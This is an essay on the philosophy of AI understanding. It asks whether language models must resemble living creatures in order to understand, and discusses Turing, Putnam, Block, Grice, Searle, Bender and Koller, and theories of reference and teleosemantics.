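# Must machine understanding resemble the thought of known intelligent creatures?

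## The demand for a biological precedent and the objection to it

Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions, reason and act. They converse fluently, but people disagree about whether they understand any of what they read and write. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

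Everything known to communicate with understanding is alive, perceives the world and has purposes of its own. A language model seems to have none of these features, and some researchers conclude that it cannot understand what it says. This reasoning is called the argument from precedent: a system cannot understand because it lacks a feature that all creatures known to understand share. Researchers who argue this way are asking for a biological precedent, meaning a living creature that has the same ability and exercises it in the same way. Others object that they are mistaking a fact about the creatures people happen to know for a limit on cognition itself.

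### Cognition, understanding and communication

Cognition is acquiring, transforming and using information to guide what a system does, whether or not the system is conscious. Definitions vary, but *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that most researchers agree it involves mechanisms such as learning, memory and decision-making that drive flexible behaviour.

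Understanding is narrower. It is a grasp of what something means, or of how it works, that supports correct use in new cases. Theories differ on what else it requires. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes two families of account. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough and succeeds on suitable tests. On model-based accounts, it needs satisfactory representations of the world, meaning internal states that stand for things and that the system uses as standing for them. The same machine can count as understanding on one account but not on the other, even when everyone agrees about what it does.

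Communication, in the broad sense, is when a sender passes information to a receiver through signals the receiver uses. Some theories of meaning also require a communicative intention, which is the speaker's intention to affect a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention.

Cognition, understanding and communication do not always occur together. Slime moulds have no neurons, yet some biologists credit them with cognition, and nobody supposes that a slime mould understands a sentence. A mechanic can understand a gearbox without communicating with anyone. A student who has memorised a proof without understanding it can dictate it to a friend, who then understands it.

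Some researchers think language models are in roughly the student's position. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines language as symbolic communication and grants that language models engage in it, and even that they "understand" language abstractly. But on this view, the words probably mean nothing to the models because they have never been thirsty or sat in a chair.

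### How a language model learns, and how an animal does

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network works from those numbers and never receives the letters. From them it computes a probability for every possible next token:

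P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model, for instance, gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a body of text from websites, books and articles that often runs to trillions of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the resulting network continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. A second stage, posttraining, makes it usable. Engineers train the network on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human judgements about which of its responses are better. For "reasoning" models, they add training that rewards solving problems by producing a long run of intermediate tokens before the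 answer.

An animal has a body to keep alive before it has much to communicate, whereas a language model is trained on millions of descriptions of thirst but has never needed to drink. The animal's signals develop around food, danger, parents and rivals that it already perceives and cares about. Human children hear speech in the presence of the people and things it concerns, and Millière and Buckner estimate that they learn from orders of magnitude fewer words than a model needs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses bodily interaction with the environment and participation in shared practices with norms, where others treat some moves as right and some as wrong.

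Two changes have made the contrast less sharp, though neither gives a model a body or a childhood. Many of the most powerful models now take in images, audio or video, which software converts into tokens as it does text, so their input is no longer only words. Training also involves more than predicting text, because human preferences shape the weights during posttraining.

Engineers trained the model to predict tokens, but this history does not show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the inference from a system's training objective to the limits of what it does the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out posttraining, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system came to do. Keller and Eisenmann offer a biological comparison. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which are simple objectives, and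 it produced territorial defence and social bonds. A simple objective can produce complicated machinery, and finding out whether it has done so in a particular model requires examining that model.

### The argument and its missing premise

In the following argument from precedent, F stands for whichever feature the defender has in mind: perception of what one talks about, purposes of one's own, or an intention to be understood.

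1. Every known creature that communicates with understanding has F.
2. A language model lacks F.
3. Therefore a language model does not understand what it says.

The conclusion does not follow without another premise, that nothing can understand without F. Every known creature that communicates with understanding also contains water. If "contains water" replaces F, both existing premises remain true, but hardly anyone would accept the conclusion on that ground. Perception and purposes look like better candidates than water, and perhaps they are, but something other than their presence in every known case has persuaded people of that.

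*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) presents a semi-formal proof that language models cannot understand their own dialogues, and supports the conclusion with an observation about people. The argument is that humans cannot learn what a language means just by listening to the radio or reading texts, and a model in training only reads texts, so its failure to understand should be unsurprising. Even if the observation is correct, it only shows what a human brain can learn from a human lifetime of such input. Applying it to a network that processes trillions of words requires the further assumption that the obstacle lies in the text and would stop any learner. That assumption may be true, but the observation about humans does not establish it.

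Defenders of the argument also disagree about what F is. The *Primer* requires emotional experience and a body that can perceive and act. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, deny that a body is necessary. They hold that intelligence requires grounding, a connection between symbols and something that gives them meaning, and that a body is only one way to get it. Known animals have both bodies and grounding, so the two sides can't settle this disagreement by surveying animals and have to argue about what a body contributes.

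The second step, that the model lacks F, is also open to dispute. A model that processes photographs has something one might call perception. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take an extreme position on whether models have purposes. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes at length, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", able to know, believe and desire things. Few people go that far, but anyone who does can readily accept the missing premise and deny that the model lacks F.

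*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also argues, from the role of bodies and shared norms in human development, that current systems are not capable of a human form of reasoning. This weaker conclusion is easy to accept, because a system with such a different history probably does reason differently, if it reasons. The dispute is over the stronger conclusion that such a system does not reason at all.

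### Three readings of the missing premise

"Nothing can understand without F" can be a claim about what the word "understand" means, a claim about the world, or a piece of advice. Each needs different support, and people confuse them.

Taken as a definition, the premise makes F part of what "understanding" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. The argument is then valid, and no experiment can refute it. Objectors answer that we then learn nothing about machines from it. If a system lacked F but did everything else that understanding does, such as grasping new cases and correcting its own mistakes, we could call that "understanding-minus" and ask the same questions about it. Objectors are also suspicious of the definition's origins. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views have human-centred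 assumptions built into them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had a related worry about settling whether machines think by looking at how people commonly use the words, which he compared to holding a Gallup poll. Someone who defends the definition can reply that a good theory of meaning requires F. In that case the argument depends on that theory, which should be examined on its merits.

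Taken as a generalisation, the premise is an empirical claim that F has accompanied understanding in every case so far and so probably always will. Objectors argue that the sample is too limited to support this. Turing had earlier made the same objection to a different generalisation. People had seen thousands of machines, all of them clumsy and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be clumsy and narrow. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He accepted learning from experience, but thought that a reliable result about such matters would need observations from a very large part of space and time. The same objection applies to a rule about all possible understanders that rests on the animals of one planet, though how much it weakens the rule depends on why F and understanding go together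 in those animals.

On the third reading, the premise is a working rule that researchers should not credit a system with understanding unless it has F. Such a rule can be sensible even if the generalisation is false. Fluent text can lead people to imagine a mind behind it. Attributing human qualities without sufficient evidence is anthropomorphism, an error that affects how people use and regulate these systems. Keller and Eisenmann report that an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing anthropomorphic language out of publications. Objectors do not usually deny this danger, but they point to the opposite one, which Voudouris and colleagues call under-attribution. A test designed for one kind of subject can miss an ability in another.

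Another problem with the rule is that researchers who apply it without exceptions will record "no understanding" for every system without F, whatever the system does. Their list of confirmed understanders will then contain only things with F, and the first step of the argument will look better supported each year. So the rule can guide research only if researchers state in advance what evidence would override it.

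### Turing and the machine that thinks differently

The objection is older than language models. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. If the interrogator is wrong as often as before, the machine plays the game well.

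Turing saw a difficulty with his imitation game. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and it would fail the game because of that difference. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

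Turing's reply works because it requires only that success in the game be sufficient for thinking, not necessary. A machine that thinks in a strange way and fails is therefore no counterexample. But if a machine's thought differs so much from ours that it cannot keep up a human conversation, the game cannot show whether it thinks, and the question of how anyone would recognise its thought remains unanswered. Even a machine that passes may have to hide what is unusual about it, as Turing expected his to do by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

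Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short controlled versions of the test. If passing is enough for understanding, the argument from precedent fails for these models whether or not they have F. Turing gave a reason to think it is enough. He observed that people ordinarily use an oral examination to discover whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine defending its sonnet under such questioning. The machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan in the first line, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Understanding supports correct use of words in new cases, and these questions test for that.

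The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviour is never enough to establish intelligence, because two systems might respond alike to everything though one is fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. His example was a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each exchange in a gigantic table of stored ones. Language models work differently. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce sentences absent from their training text and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's case still shows why passing a test does not settle the question, since how a system produces its answers can matter too. It leaves open how closely that process must resemble ours.

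### Putnam's octopus

Turing had already argued that electricity, which people in his day made much of, was a superficial resemblance between computers and nervous systems. His evidence was Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, the nineteenth-century forerunner of the computer, which was to work by wheels and cards alone and was in the relevant sense equivalent to an electronic machine. To find a real resemblance, he thought, one should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

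Putnam turned this into a theory in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). His opponents held that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. He argued that they would have to find a state that is possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs, because he was certain that octopuses, which are molluscs, feel pain. The state must be impossible in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain, and it must occur in any extraterrestrial that can. His opponents would also need to find a matching physical state for every other mental state. If hunger has different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals, that alone refutes their theory.

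Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state rather than a brain state. A functional state is defined by the inputs that cause it, the other states it leads to, and the behaviour it produces, each with some probability. Very different materials can have the same pattern of causes and effects, just as clocks can be made of very different materials. The thesis that different physical structures can produce the same kind of mental state is called multiple realisability. It undercuts any version of the argument from precedent in which F is a kind of tissue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many regarded functionalism as less "chauvinistic" towards other species for this reason, though some philosophers have since argued that the brain-state theory may be more inclusive than its critics assumed.

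Putnam considered this the more plausible hypothesis but did not claim to have proved it, and he acknowledged that convergent evolution could count against it. The octopus eye and the mammalian eye evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with virtually identical structures. Evolution might also converge everywhere on one physical basis for pain, which Putnam thought was an ambitious hypothesis but a possible one.

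His theory also supports machine understanding less than people sometimes suppose. When he sketched the organisation that a creature needs in order to feel pain, he included something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. These closely resemble purposes and perception. A functionalist can drop the demand for neurons and still require F, as a condition on how the parts of a system work together. But pain is a favourable case for such requirements. Understanding a sentence might need fewer or different ones, and multiple realisability does not settle whether it does.

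### Block's two errors

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block named two errors a theory of mind can make about unfamiliar systems. A theory is chauvinist if it denies minds to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to systems that lack them. Functionalists consider the brain-state theory chauvinist because it excludes brainless creatures that have minds. Block argued that functionalism itself makes one error or the other, depending on how it is formulated.

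To illustrate liberalism, the fault of attributing minds to things that lack them, Block imagined a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows a letter. When the card reads G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. Every other man has a similar job, and together they reproduce the whole pattern of states that describes you. If a mind is nothing more than that pattern, this system has the same mental states as you, including pain. Block found that very hard to believe, at least for conscious sensation, but he allowed that a system that carried out human psychological processes in this way might well have states such as remembering a fact.

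One remedy, counting only systems with the same underlying psychology as humans, is too strict. Suppose that people meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and study their science, and find them about as different from us as one person is from another. Psychologists on both sides then discover that Martian minds rely on memory where human minds compute, and infer from a few axioms with many rules where ours use many axioms and few rules. To conclude from this that the Martians never believed their own results would be what Block called "crude human chauvinism". Even if likeness to us is a condition on our recognising a mind, he asked, why think it is a condition on having one? This is the gap between the working rule and the generalisation. Recent writers on language models call a related mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which is to treat any difference from the human way of solving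 a task as proof that the competence is not real.

Block also gives defenders of precedent some support. He held that if the only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its inner workings are reasons for doubt. Nobody built the Martians to resemble humans, so their conversation is independent evidence that they have minds. A language model, however, is trained to resemble a human speaker by imitating an enormous quantity of human writing, which brings it close to the case Block described. Its differences from animals are therefore fair grounds for suspicion, at least until there is some reason besides its sounding like us to credit it with understanding.

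Block doubted that any version of functionalism could avoid both errors. The first difficulty is how to describe a mind's inputs and outputs. If a theory describes them as nerve impulses, no machine qualifies as having a mind. If it describes them merely as inputs and outputs of some sort, a rich man could give a small country's economy a mind by manipulating its finances cleverly enough. A universal psychology, a theory of what all minds have in common, including Martian ones, would help. But to build that theory, one must first decide which systems to study as minds, and Block saw no way to begin except from intuition. He expected the result to depend somewhat on which new organisms people happened to discover first.

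## What theories of meaning and knowledge require of a communicator

Block expected any general theory of minds to depend somewhat on which organisms people had met. Theories of meaning and knowledge may have the same problem, because philosophers built most of them by thinking about adult humans. They are also the most likely to support the argument from precedent, because a theory that explained why some feature F is necessary for understanding would supply the argument's missing premise. The explanation would have to hold even for creatures that nobody had in mind when the theory was written.

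The theories also differ in subject. Some concern what it takes to mean or know something, and others concern why a word or a state inside a system is about one thing rather than another.

### Grice and the intention to be understood

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice separated two senses of "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles, but nobody means anything by them. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and here somebody does mean something, namely the person who rang. Grice wanted to know what the second case adds. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out his answer as three nested intentions. A speaker S means something by an utterance if S intends:

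1. that an audience A form a certain belief or other response;
2. that A recognise that S intends this;
3. that A's recognition be part of why A forms the belief.

Grice had a reason for each addition to the first clause. A murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene so that a detective will suspect that man. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he hides the intention, and he hasn't told the detective anything. If you show a man a photograph of his wife with a lover, his belief doesn't depend on recognising your intention, because he would believe what he saw even if he had found the photograph in the street. If you draw him a picture instead, it will persuade him only if he thinks you are trying to tell him something.

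These arguments would apply equally to a Martian. They establish a condition on telling somebody something, but they do not show that all use of language involves such intentions, or that a hearer needs them to understand. Leighton gives cases where such intentions seem to be missing. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit communicates well, though she probably does not intend her mother to recognise her intention. A judge's "I hereby sentence you" has its effect because of the judge's office. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, a passer-by who reads it can sensibly fetch an umbrella.

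Most animal signals probably fail Grice's test. An alarm call can send the neighbours up a tree whether or not the caller wants anyone to recognise an intention, and only experiments could show that callers of a particular species want this. Leighton thinks that language models fail the test too, but warns against concluding too much from this. People infer from a model's lack of Grice's nested intentions that it has no goals of any kind, and then that its sentences are not about anything, but neither step follows. Humans also supply intentions from outside the model. A tenant who asks a model to draft a complaint and then sends it to the landlord certainly means what it says.

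In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the assumption that the model has no intentions of its own. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. As Millière and Buckner explain their argument, answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that the model answers also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to it. A sceptic can argue in reverse that the model doesn't really answer, because it has no intentions. Grice's account can't settle this dispute, because it specifies the content of the intentions that meaning requires but not what kind of thing can have them. Excluding machines on Gricean grounds therefore also requires a theory of what an intention is.

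### The enactive view and the charge of begging the question

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, say language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They distinguish it from the "worldly" knowledge that humans ordinarily have and ask how much worldly knowledge a model might recover. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply in *LLMs don’t know anything* that a model has neither kind.

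Alva Noë and Evan Thompson are leading defenders of enactivism, the view that cognition is something living beings do in dealing with their surroundings. Sugar is food only for something that has to eat, and enactivists hold that all significance begins with such needs. On this view, knowing consists in making differences that one needs or wants to make. Goddu and colleagues point out that "instrumental" already has a meaning in the study of animal learning, where it describes an animal's knowledge of how outcomes depend on its own actions. A rat that presses a lever to get food is the standard example of an animal with this knowledge.

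The main argument against models concerns causes. Imagine watching coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. You can soon predict the next colour without any idea that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or of what would change it. Statisticians who study causation, following Judea Pearl, write the difference like this:

P(red next | you see yellow) versus P(red next | do(yellow))

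The probability of red is high when you see that the wall is yellow. But if you make the wall yellow yourself, say with a torch, red is no more likely than it was before. Goddu and colleagues claim that no amount of prediction can yield the idea of making something happen. They say children develop this idea through experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

This is a serious argument, and it applies to any learner that only watches, including a living creature. But the evidence about children shows how humans acquire the idea of a cause, not whether there are other ways to acquire it. Text also differs from the lights on the wall because it is full of reports of interventions, such as someone cutting the red wire and the alarm stopping. A model's data therefore contain more than passive sequences. These reports don't prove that a model could get the concept of a cause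 from reading, since human readers who learn from them already have it. Posttraining also rewards models for the results of their own outputs, and a model that writes a program, runs it and receives an error message is seeing a consequence of what it wrote.

The letter's other argument is that a language model is a tool and does not become the thing it models, just as a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Critics say this style of argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Cappelen and Dever make this objection to people who call ChatGPT "just autocomplete". Anyone who infers that description from how engineers trained the system commits the redescription fallacy. A sceptic may add that text prediction explains everything the system does. The sceptic then either counts understanding questions as part of "everything", which concedes the point, or excludes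 it, which assumes the conclusion.

Their targets were mostly journalists and bloggers, but the charge fits the comparison with maps quite well. A model steam engine is also a steam engine. The two sides disagree about whether a language model is more like that engine or more like a map, and the word "model" can't settle this because it applies to both.

Enactivists have a better reply than the map example. An answer from ChatGPT is correct or useful "only by our lights", as Goddu and colleagues put it in their letter, because nothing goes well or badly for ChatGPT itself. This gives a reason why needs might matter: a system without them has no success or failure of its own. But the reason is incomplete, because people know many things that make no difference to them, such as the name of a river they will never visit. An enactivist can answer that it is enough for the person to be an organism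 with other needs. The requirement is then that every knower must have some needs, and the letter's main support for it is that the knowers we are used to have them.

### Searle's room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, unable to read Chinese, while people outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters. He uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The people outside call their sheets questions and his sheets answers, though he doesn't know this. The rules are so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

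One reply is that Searle is only part of what produces the answers. The whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, just as a speaker understands English although none of her individual neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that anything inside him that understands Chinese must be him. After memorising the rules, he could discuss a novel in Chinese and be unable to say in English what it was about. He seems more like two systems sharing a head than one person who doesn't understand. Many people find that absurd, but their intuition concerns a case very different from any we have met.

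Language models multiply and add billions of numbers that training produced, rather than consulting a rulebook that someone wrote. For Searle this difference would not matter, since a person with enough patience could do the arithmetic by hand. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that training a system on a task about word order does not by itself show that the system has only word order. That conclusion needs a further premise, which he takes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, that syntax alone neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it. He regards this premise as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

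The Churchlands compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, light is an electromagnetic wave, and a moving magnet makes electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. This is because the man waves the magnet far too slowly, but somebody in the nineteenth century could have concluded that electromagnetism is not enough for light. A man shuffling characters by hand may likewise be a poor guide to what happens at another speed and scale.

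Searle thought we rightly attribute beliefs to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of stuff similar to ours. But he did not restrict minds to that stuff. He considered it an open empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry could have minds, like the question of whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. His Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He said only that brains have the causal powers that would be sufficient, and he had no account of those powers that would let anyone check whether a new system has them.

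### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that is closer to how language models learn. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. O then cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place.

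Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, though a vague "Great idea!" might satisfy A. Finally, A reports that an angry bear is attacking and that there are only some sticks to hand. O cannot tell A what to do.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey:

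M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of pairs of an expression and an intent that go together. To understand an expression is to find the intent that goes with it, an account clearly influenced by Grice. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as bears, but the octopus receives only expressions. On this argument, a system that learns from the form of language alone has no access to the intents.

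The octopus case is an odd one to cite for the view that understanding needs a living body. The octopus is alive, perceives the sea around it, and cuts the cable because it is lonely. It still fails to understand, because it has had no contact with the particular things that A and B discuss. A human child who grew up with nothing but the telegraph would lack that contact too, so the requirement for it comes from an argument about data and depends very little on the precedent of known intelligent creatures.

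The simplest reply to the bear story is that current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. If O's failure to give such advice was the evidence that O did not understand, that evidence is missing for these models. Bender and Koller can answer that the failure was only a symptom of not understanding, and that enough text will hide it. Their argument then rests entirely on their definition of meaning, and the bear story adds nothing to it.

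Another reply disputes the definition. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that the meaning of many words lies in their relations to other words. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, means something although nobody has ever encountered one, and text is a rich source of evidence about such relations. Søgaard argues that these relations can also help to fix what words refer to. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The points are arranged similarly enough across languages that a program can match English words with German ones without learning from any translated texts. In his view this would be impossible if models had learnt only syntax and relations between pieces of text. He claims that it shows only "weak" reference, which is to another representation of the world rather than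 to the world itself. That restriction is wise, because two systems trained only on text could match their words with each other without either having encountered the things those words refer to.

The case also describes current models less well than it described those of 2020. In an updated version, O would receive captioned photographs of the islands, A would mark O's replies as good or bad, and O would have a lever that works a machine on the beach and reports the result. These additions correspond to training on images, human feedback and tool use. Bender and Koller aimed their argument at learning from form alone, and accepted that a learner might get at meaning if its data included something connected to the world. Their argument therefore still applies to models trained only on text, and to the text-only part of other models' training, but it no longer covers everything that many models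 learn from. Searle would not have been persuaded by the additions. In response to the proposal to put the room inside a robot with a camera, he answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols he could not read.

### Causal theories and the name of a dog

Both the octopus case and the enactive view rest on the assumption that a speaker must have its own contact with the world. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed causal theories of reference, in which a speaker can have this contact through other people.

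In 1957 the staff of the Soviet space programme named a stray dog from Moscow "Laika" and put her into orbit on Sputnik 2. Kripke calls such a naming a baptism. The staff used the name with officials, who used it with reporters, most of whom never saw the dog. Readers picked it up and used it in books and later on websites. Decades afterwards, engineers trained a language model on some of those web pages, and it learnt to continue text about the first animal to orbit the Earth with "Laika". When a user now asks which animal that was, the model outputs "Laika", and a causal path connects that output to the dog.

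A path matters more than a description in the speaker's head because people refer successfully with very poor descriptions. For decades, books reported that Laika survived for days in orbit. In 2002 a Russian scientist disclosed that she had died of overheating within hours. The writers had still been referring to Laika, and not to some other dog that fit their description. Kripke gave such arguments from error and from ignorance, and Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply them to models. If humans can refer to Laika while knowing little about her and believing falsehoods, a model's patchy knowledge and lack of eyes don't prevent its words from referring to her.

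Kripke required that someone who receives a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear about Laika and give the name to your cat, you have started a new chain of use. The chain may also break at a language model if the model can't have the required intention. Millière and Buckner set out several answers to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers built it to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp thinks the requirement was a mistake, since people can pass on a name by repeating it involuntarily. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald regard models as cultural technologies whose text inherits its meaning from the text they learnt from.

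Inheritance cannot explain how new names refer. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls one tower "Crow's Keep". Nobody has used that name for that tower before, so there is no chain of earlier uses for the model to join. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit the model with an intention to refer if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp proposes a simpler capacity to have a particular thing in mind. Either answer raises again the question about intentions that Grice's theory left open.

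If one of Laika's keepers had taught a parrot to say her name, on Pepp's account the parrot's squawk could refer to Laika, but hardly anyone would say that the parrot understood the name. So a causal theory of reference cannot prove that a model understands. It does defeat one version of the argument from precedent, in which F is first-hand perception of whatever one talks about, because almost nobody who has used the name "Laika" ever perceived the dog.

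### Removing the human parts from a theory

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) accept that the content of an AI system's outputs depends on factors outside the system, but argue that existing theories of this type are built around humans. They propose identifying what a human feature does in the theory, then describing that function without mentioning the feature. For example, Kripke's theory of reference relies on a baptism and on speakers' intentions to preserve reference. They redescribe these as an event that anchors a term to something and a process that keeps it anchored. Intentions play these roles in humans, but something else might play them in a system that lacks intentions.

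Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a very poor score of 550. She asks what *makes* the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons each and a list of about 100,000 numbers that represents her life, but none of this answers her question. The same network, trained on different data, might have guessed people's favourite films. SmartCredit's designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors' scores. On their theory, this history makes the 550 about credit risk, although SmartCredit has never intended anything.

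It is hard to know how many features of a theory to remove, because nothing in the theory identifies which ones matter and which merely happened to be present in its first examples. Removing too few excludes Martians, which is Block's chauvinism, while removing too many makes a thermometer count as a communicator. To guide this choice, Cappelen and Dever suggest a principle that favours whichever way of assigning content lets a system's interpreters gain the most knowledge. The principle suits Lucie, who wants to know what her score means. But it makes the content of SmartCredit's output depend on what humans can learn from it, and a newspaper also has a great deal of content in that sense without understanding any of it.

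### The frog, the fly and the rater

Carrying information is not enough for representation, because a representation must be capable of being incorrect. Millière and Buckner explain this with the example of a frog that snaps its tongue at a passing fly, and then does the same when a bee passes. It is natural to say that the state in the frog's nervous system that caused the movement represents a fly. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies-or-bees, so the frog was right both times and could never be wrong about anything.

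Teleosemantics uses a state's history to explain how it can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestors survive, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, the state that flies trigger in a frog has the function of indicating flies because catching flies fed earlier frogs, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it. On this view, a state needs a history of selection to have content, and the frog's state easily meets that condition.

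In Ruth Millikan's version, as Leighton presents it, the functions are biological, which would exclude every machine. But the argument from error requires only that something in a system's past determine what its states are supposed to do, and Millière and Buckner count learning as a process that can do this. The biological requirement appears to come from the theory's use of frogs as an example.

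Pretraining a language model may not qualify as selection, because it repeatedly adjusts one network, whereas evolution sorts among many variants. Training by reward looks more like selection, because the model produces several answers and the program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. A harder problem is what the training selects for. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the next token, so at most it gives internal states functions that concern text. Patrick Butlin, whose argument Millière and Buckner cite, concluded that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective for representing the world. Mollo and Millière answer that when human raters prefer factually accurate answers, posttraining keeps internal states that contribute to accuracy, and those states can thereby acquire the function of representing how things are. If so, images and a body may be neither necessary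 nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

The frog example raises a problem for this answer too. Critics of teleosemantics have long asked why the frog's state should mean "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing", since snapping at small dark moving things also fed its ancestors. Raters have limited knowledge and reward what seems accurate to them, so training could have selected the model's states for tracking the truth or for tracking what raters approve of. Where the two differ, the second description fits the training history better. The problem is smaller when a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code, because approval then depends on whether the code works.

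Søgaard objects to the emphasis on posttraining. Suppose a pretrained model happens to be perfect already, so that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. The networks before and after fine-tuning are then identical, yet on Mollo and Millière's view only the fine-tuned one refers to the world. Engineers copy models constantly, so he expects this view to have absurd results. Defenders of teleosemantics have met this objection before, in Donald Davidson's example of lightning that strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact molecular copy of him. If content requires history, the copy has no thoughts, at least at first, and many teleosemanticists accept that. Even if that reply fails, the objection counts equally against what the theory implies about frogs, so it cannot justify treating machines differently.

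### Kinds of knowledge, from worms to models

The enactivists disagree with Yildirim and Paul partly because the enactivists treat knowledge as a single thing that a system has or lacks, while Yildirim and Paul sort it into kinds. Paul's 2026 taxonomy takes a classification that began with organisms and extends it to machines, ranging from the worm *C. elegans* to language models.

The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It normally crawls towards salt, but it learns to avoid salt after going hungry in a salty place. It is much less clear whether the worm grasps that its own crawling brings it to food, so it may not have instrumental knowledge as Goddu and colleagues define it. It comes closer to meeting Yildirim and Paul's definition, which requires only the right abilities.

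Yildirim and Paul also credit language models with instrumental knowledge of the tasks they can do, such as summarising a report or solving an equation. Worldly knowledge would also require a structured model of the things and processes that the task concerns. Building on their work, Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as an internal structure that mirrors relations among things in the system's environment and that the system's success depends on. In a model of a town, for instance, the states for neighbouring streets might also be neighbours, and disturbing them would spoil the system's directions. Yildirim and Paul think that language models could recover worldly knowledge by degrees. They expect the amount to depend on a trade-off between the demands of the task and the resources that a richer world model requires. If a simple regularity is enough to get the answer, training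 does not favour a richer one.

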